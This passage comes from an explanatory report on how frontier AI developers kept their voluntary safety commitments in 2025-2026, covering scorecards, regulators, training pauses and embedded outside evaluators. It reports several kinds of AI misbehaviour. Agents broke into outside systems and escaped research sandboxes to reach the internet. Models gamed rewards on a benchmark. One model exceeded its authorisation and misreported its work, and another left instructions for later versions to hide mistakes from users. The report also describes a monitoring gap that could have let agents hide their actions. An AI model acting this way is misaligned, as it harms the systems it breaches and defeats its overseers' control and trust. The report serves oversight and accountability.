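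Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company meets, borrowed from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what competitors already promise. A company that copied the best available provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a good part of the shortfall is hard to attribute to the novelty of the technology.

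The frameworks do particularly badly on outside scrutiny. All twelve scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could report their findings without interference or suppression. Seven scored zero on internal audit. G42, an Emirati company, promises a yearly external audit of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic promised a roughly yearly outside review, limited to whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI promises outside testing of its security controls and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework as a whole.

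SaferAI also found that two companies had softened their language. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed it to letting outside experts test its safeguards, and to telling law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. In the final version of August 2025, xAI dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" tell law enforcement. Google DeepMind's second framework defined one threshold for AI research partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress. The third replaced this with an acceleration from "historical rates", and it allows the company to justify a release partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. This last change seems more worrying, because it makes each company's caution depend on its least cautious rival.

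Neither company published a clear justification for these changes. In February 2026, however, Anthropic explained at length why it was removing its promise to pause unilaterally, which makes that change easier to judge. SaferAI scored the previous version of Anthropic's commitments, so the 34% it gave is out of date.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these scores. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high to catch anything. Rankings also depend on the method used. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. METR's comparison of the same twelve frameworks avoids this problem by recording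 what each contains without scoring it, so it also doesn't show which of two thresholds is better.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. Seven volunteer experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from safety frameworks to current harms. They used public material and an optional company survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

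OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had all fallen since the previous edition in December 2025, and only Meta had risen. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers controlling much more capable future systems. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines.

The survey let companies respond before the grades came out. Five of the nine did, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Three of those four got an F. Not answering probably hurt their grades, since the panel then had only public documents to go on, but these companies also publish rather little.

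The institute is not neutral. Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* appears alongside news of its multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, launched in February 2026, and bad grades help that campaign. The outside panel only partly solves this problem, because the institute chooses the indicators and assembles the evidence. The overall grade also covers much more than compliance. For example, the reviewers criticised Anthropic over its military work, which has little to do with whether the company kept a promise about testing. The evidence cutoff was 3 June, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), so OpenAI's C does not reflect the Hugging Face breach.

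The table lists these marks in three columns: scores on the White House pledges as of the end of 2024, SaferAI's framework scores, and the overall grades of July 2026.

| Company | White House pledges | Safety framework | Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
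| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None published | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead every column. This is some evidence that the scorers are picking up a real difference, but only weak evidence, because all three exercises reward companies that publish a lot. The score levels are not comparable across exercises because they measure different things. OpenAI gets 83% for whether it published something relevant and 33% for what its policy would commit it to.

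Testing models directly reduces this dependence on paperwork. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warned that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has since launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

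The benchmark has only 25 scenarios, and an outside tracker cannot access internal models such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. However, its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant to interpreting OpenAI's position at the top of the list.

### Missed deadlines and late reports

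Six Seoul signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, missed the February 2025 deadline for a safety framework and still had not published one when SaferAI did its scoring. This was clear non-compliance, but no official consequence followed.

Mistral signed the EU code of practice, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. It may therefore end up giving regulators, under a law, the framework it promised the public at Seoul.

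xAI's case is messier. It met the deadline only with a draft. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a short public report on a model's tests and limits), despite having committed itself to sharing evaluation results. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. xAI then published its final framework in August, without those thresholds. xAI could fairly reply that a draft is only a draft. But if a company can remove a threshold just after its model has passed it, the threshold was never much of a constraint.

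The best-known dispute concerns Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in March 2025 without a model card. It published one about three weeks later and explained the delay by saying that the March version was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

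Google's critics have the stronger argument on substance, because people were already using the model and a safety report is most useful before they start. Google has a defence on the wording, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publishing a report or specifies whether an "experimental" release counts. A body responsible for interpreting the commitments could have ruled on both questions, but none existed, so the MPs and Google were left with different readings.

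### What government testers can see

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. No law requires developers to give it access. A company that cooperates decides which model to share, how long before release, and which safeguards to switch off. The testers can learn things that readers of public documents cannot, such as how well a model attacks a simulated network. They may not see how the company trained the model or how its staff use it.

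The American arrangement began similarly, with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Wang and colleagues recorded that, at the end of that year, these were the only two of the 16 White House signatories to earn the point for sharing non-public information with a government. The team found no public evidence that the other 14 shared this kind of information, though they dealt with governments in many ways, including as suppliers.

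The US government became more forceful in 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities. An American developer would find such a request hard to refuse, whatever its formal status, so this kind of testing is not fully voluntary.

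Neither institute is responsible for deciding whether a company has kept its promises. Their tests measure what a model can do, but the company still decides whether an alarming result matters. The developer also partly controls what the public learns, since no company's framework guarantees outside testers the freedom to publish. The testers may need checking too. After the agent incidents of 2026, the UK's data protection regulator questioned the AI Security Institute as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

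### Supervision with a law behind it

That regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can enforce data protection law but not the promises made at the White House or in Seoul. In October 2026 it reported on two years of supervising the companies behind the main AI models. Ten of them had made changes or committed to make them: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The changes included clearer information about how they use personal data, better ways for people to exercise their rights over it, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

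DeepSeek signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments and failed the AI Safety Index, and Apple came last on the White House pledges. Both nevertheless agreed to changes when asked by the ICO, a regulator with legal powers. Under a voluntary scheme, an uncooperative company can stop replying. An eleventh company, xAI, dropped out of the programme because the ICO opened a formal investigation into Grok and paused its other engagement with the company.

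The ICO's account also has weaknesses. It is a regulator's report on its own success, and "committed to make" means that some of the changes are still promises. Unlike many other promises, though, these are backed by a regulator that is monitoring progress and can punish a company that breaks the underlying law. Punishment can take years. TikTok agreed only in September 2026 to pay a £12.7 million fine that the ICO had imposed in 2023. Negotiation can be faster. In January, the ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) had already described changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, including halts to some data processing until organisations could meet their legal obligations.

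The ICO also conceded that current model training methods are technically difficult to reconcile with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. This suggests that even a binding rule can be relaxed when a whole industry would struggle to comply.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers much closer to the subject of the voluntary pledges. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, including on safety testing, and to evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can impose a fine solely for supplying misleading information. For the public, the weakness of these powers is that what a company sends to the Commission can stay confidential.

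California's penalties for departing from a published framework are up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the law remains unclear on what counts as a violation. A court could presumably decide whether a company published a report it had promised, but would have much more trouble deciding whether a company had kept a promise to act "as appropriate".

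The ICO may be the more useful body for the agent incidents of 2026, although data protection seems an indirect way to deal with an AI system that breaks into a company's servers. The ICO has asked several developers and their testing partners what risk assessments they had made and what safeguards they had in place at the time. It has also invited evidence on AI agents until 20 November, for future guidance and a statutory code of practice. Its enquiries into the incidents were still open when it published the October report.

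## Have developers held back a model or a training run?

In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice, restricted one model and cancelled the release of another, while Anthropic paused some of its training and testing. At Seoul, both companies had promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below thresholds set in advance, but hardly any of these cases met that condition. The companies paused training because models had already accessed systems they were not supposed to, and most of the work resumed within weeks.

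Anthropic had also dropped its general promise to pause, five months before it disclosed its own incidents.

### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework from any developer. In version 2.2 (2025), the company still called it a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

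Like other frameworks, the policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. The stricter safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, also applied if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures, provided they reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

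A footnote also contained an exception for competition. Williams and Freund describe how it widened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival heading for a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

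Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first category includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hopes to advance the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

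An appendix keeps some narrower promises to delay:

- If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic believes it no longer has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor at the same level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.
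- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. They also don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is arguably the most dangerous situation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still listed the competitor appendix.

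### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. The US government had also made little progress on safety rules. Some safeguards that Anthropic had planned for future models, such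 as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build.

Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Rivals' frameworks probably create the same incentive.

Williams and Freund's criticisms mostly concern how the pause promise affected Anthropic's reputation. Deploying a model in breach of the promise would have attracted a lot of scrutiny. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It could conclude in one that the risk is too high and explain why it is going ahead anyway, which would probably attract less scrutiny. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will drop their own pause promises without becoming more transparent.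 Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding, despite the footnote. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

They still came to a fairly positive view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

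Version 3.0 also dropped references to cyber operations, which version 2.2 had listed as a capability under investigation. Anthropic gave no explanation in the new policy. Anthropic's most serious known incidents of 2026 were all cyber incidents.

### Clauses about rivals at other companies

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

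SaferAI found that Google DeepMind can justify a release partly by how little risk it adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's 2025 framework has no separate clause like this, but it reserves its critical level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. Once a competitor's model could enable the same attack, Meta might argue that its own model no longer met that definition.

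OpenAI did not rely on its clause when it released GPT-6 Astra. It argued that Astra's safeguards were good enough in themselves.

### The holds of 2026

Three of the six holds listed here interrupted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for completing tasks. The tasks often involve running code and using software tools, so a model can break into computer systems during training.

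| Hold | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face breach and early signs of Critical cyber ability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic's evaluation pause | Claude models' unauthorised access to outside systems | External cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Over by 31 August |
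| Anthropic's training pause | The same incidents | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber rating | General access to its most advanced cyber abilities | From September, with no end date announced at the start |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | 11 days |
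| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | The planned October release | Cancelled |

### OpenAI's August pause

Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then let work resume case by case. On 7 August it slowed the development of Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

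OpenAI disclosed the wider pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued.

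OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, saying its new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI estimated that, of these changes, monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also reported considerable delays to its research. The evidence for the dates of the pause and the quality of the new controls comes from OpenAI itself. METR's August investigation examined how the agents behaved during the attack, so it does not settle either point.

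### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

The Astra case comes closest to how a safety framework is supposed to work, because OpenAI restricted the model after rating it Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI chose these limits itself, whereas it had restricted GPT-5.6 earlier in the summer at the US government's request.

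OpenAI released Astra after a short delay, about a month after first suspecting that it might be Critical. Its case for release depended heavily on its own tests. In one, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the benchmark behind the Hugging Face breach and checked whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

The UK's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results when it tested Astra without its standard safeguards. Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The tests were different, so the results do not strictly conflict, but they suggest that a developer should not rely too heavily on a perfect score in a test it designed.

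### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, OpenAI missed its own standard by about two hours.

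OpenAI then stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models, a broader halt than the one in August. It assigned teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services, and used these to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

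OpenAI said it resumed because it had made the repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". This assurance is limited because it does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so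 outsiders could not confirm that OpenAI had solved its security problems before training resumed.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

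Jain said OpenAI wanted the model to give up less easily on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model is also more likely to keep going when it should stop.

OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best example of voluntary restraint in 2026. OpenAI made the decision because of its own test results, before the model had harmed anyone. The September incident involved a different model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* described the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

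There are some reasons for caution in treating this as restraint for safety's sake. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify them, so outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell. OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to sell the model, since one that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product. The product line continued, and Gray Swan's tracker includes a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

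### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's pauses followed the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July and a fourth that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute said Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

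During the pause, Anthropic built software that detects a model trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. It restarted external evaluations after asking testers to keep models offline by default, state clearly what is out of bounds, check that each task can be solved, and monitor the model live. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. Some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until Anthropic improved its detection software.

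Anthropic stopped less than OpenAI did and took a narrower approach, according to Dey in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. The pause was still a change of position, because the company had previously said it would not need one if its safety guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

It is unclear whether Anthropic would have noticed the problem on its own. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment of the incidents that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

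Anthropic had also held back earlier in the year, before any public incident. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. These decisions are better evidence of foresight than the August pause, although fixing faulty training also improves the product.

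### Delays that are harder to classify

A company can keep a model unreleased for reasons unrelated to safety. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). This does not show that Anthropic was withholding the model, which might have been unfinished or too expensive to run.

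Meta's stated delay of its Muse model is also hard to assess. Companies often release software late, and without a specific test result, a date and a condition for release, outsiders cannot tell a safety delay from an ordinary one.

### Does voluntary restraint work?

On an optimistic reading, companies in a fierce commercial race stopped valuable work without a legal order. OpenAI paused for two weeks, apparently without a competitor promising to do the same, which somewhat weakens the argument that no developer can stop alone. OpenAI also responded more broadly in September than in August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who wondered whether the pauses were a success for an open letter in which AI company employees had asked for a way to slow development. But Roon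 also wanted the next pause to come before a loss of control.

The pessimistic reading is that the pauses were brief, came after harm, and ended when the companies chose. OpenAI's two general training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at trillion-dollar valuations, so they had a strong interest in looking responsible after embarrassing incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

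The pessimistic reading fits the training pauses better, but the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the optimistic one. None of these cases tested the hardest part of the Seoul promise. OpenAI and Anthropic each believed they could fix the problem within weeks. Neither had to decide whether to stop indefinitely if it could not make a model safe and a competitor was moving ahead. Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation.

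OpenAI's record also gives reason to doubt a company's judgement about when to resume training. It resumed its largest training run on 28 August because it believed its new controls were adequate, but another of its models reached the internet 23 days later.

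## What did developers promise in autumn 2026?

After the Hugging Face breach, developers made new promises, mostly about letting outsiders check their safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to have evaluators work inside their companies, six companies signed an accord at the White House, and several signed a declaration in Paris. Company leaders also called for slower progress, but they mostly asked governments and competitors to help arrange it.

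### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the total soon passed 1,200. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

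The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, so signing did not commit anyone to slowing down.

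According to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. The letter was therefore closer to a shared industry position than to a staff revolt. Its signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, which was also Anthropic's main argument in February for dropping its promise to pause.

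### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build more advanced AI and that the Hugging Face breach had shown how badly agents could depart from what their developers wanted.

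Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access to verify its safety practices, report incidents and assess its models and how it trains them.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked development.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible, while recognising how hard it is to verify that those states keep their word.

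Anthropic committed on its own to admitting the evaluators, which requires no one else's agreement. Admitting them does not slow development, so any limit on speed would have to come from the agreements between companies or governments.

Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Of the three, only Altman made a specific promise that outsiders could check.

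Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less enthusiastic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported him saying that a company should not release a product if it is not confident the product is safe. His rule covers only releases, so it would not apply to the internal research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

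President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

### How an embedded evaluator would work

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, whereas an outside tester typically examines a model before release and reports on how it performed. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, Anthropic said embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. They could also verify whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, which the White House and Seoul texts had not assigned anyone to do.

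Evaluators' conversations with staff may matter as much as their access to models. For example, an evaluator who could talk to several OpenAI teams might have connected the warning signs that the company missed before the Hugging Face breach.

An evaluator's independence is harder to arrange. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for evaluators on the day of Anthropic's announcement. The researchers said that AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings.

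Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic chose as its first partner, seems to fail the condition about other business. The two companies have had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

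METR is in a better position because it says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an evaluator with its own money needs the developer's invitation, so a company can choose reviewers it expects to be sympathetic.

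The right to publish has caused the most difficult negotiations. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This fear is partly reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But to judge the risk, outsiders may need the information that a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model.

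The published terms cover access and reporting, and they do not appear to let any evaluator delay a release or a training run. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Bank inspectors, however, work for authorities that can order a bank to change its practices. The Decoder reported that Amodei had called in June for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. Embedded evaluators provide some of the information such an agency would need, but they do not have its authority.

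### The evaluators at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

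These terms are much stronger than anything in the safety frameworks that SaferAI assessed in 2025, none of which included a promise that outside evaluators could report without interference. But they apply to only one of Anthropic's evaluators, METR. The company is developing three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. At the highest level, METR has similar publication rights and much wider access.

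SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, and it was also in talks with Hugging Face.

On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two other sections of the August report. These reviews may not have resulted from the new access, because METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports from outside since October 2025. A better test of the access will be whether METR publishes something embarrassing to Anthropic that it could only have learned from inside.

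### The evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations will see some of what OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo has the clearest assignment. Its team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. There is some reason for concern, since OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for later versions to hide mistakes from users, according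 to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* on the Russian technology site The Geek. The site said Apollo's start date was still unknown.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, privileged information or model design |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Models' behaviour and safeguards | Early stage, with less access than METR |
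| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological part of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist their developers | Four months, with limits on which staff it can talk to |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
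| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

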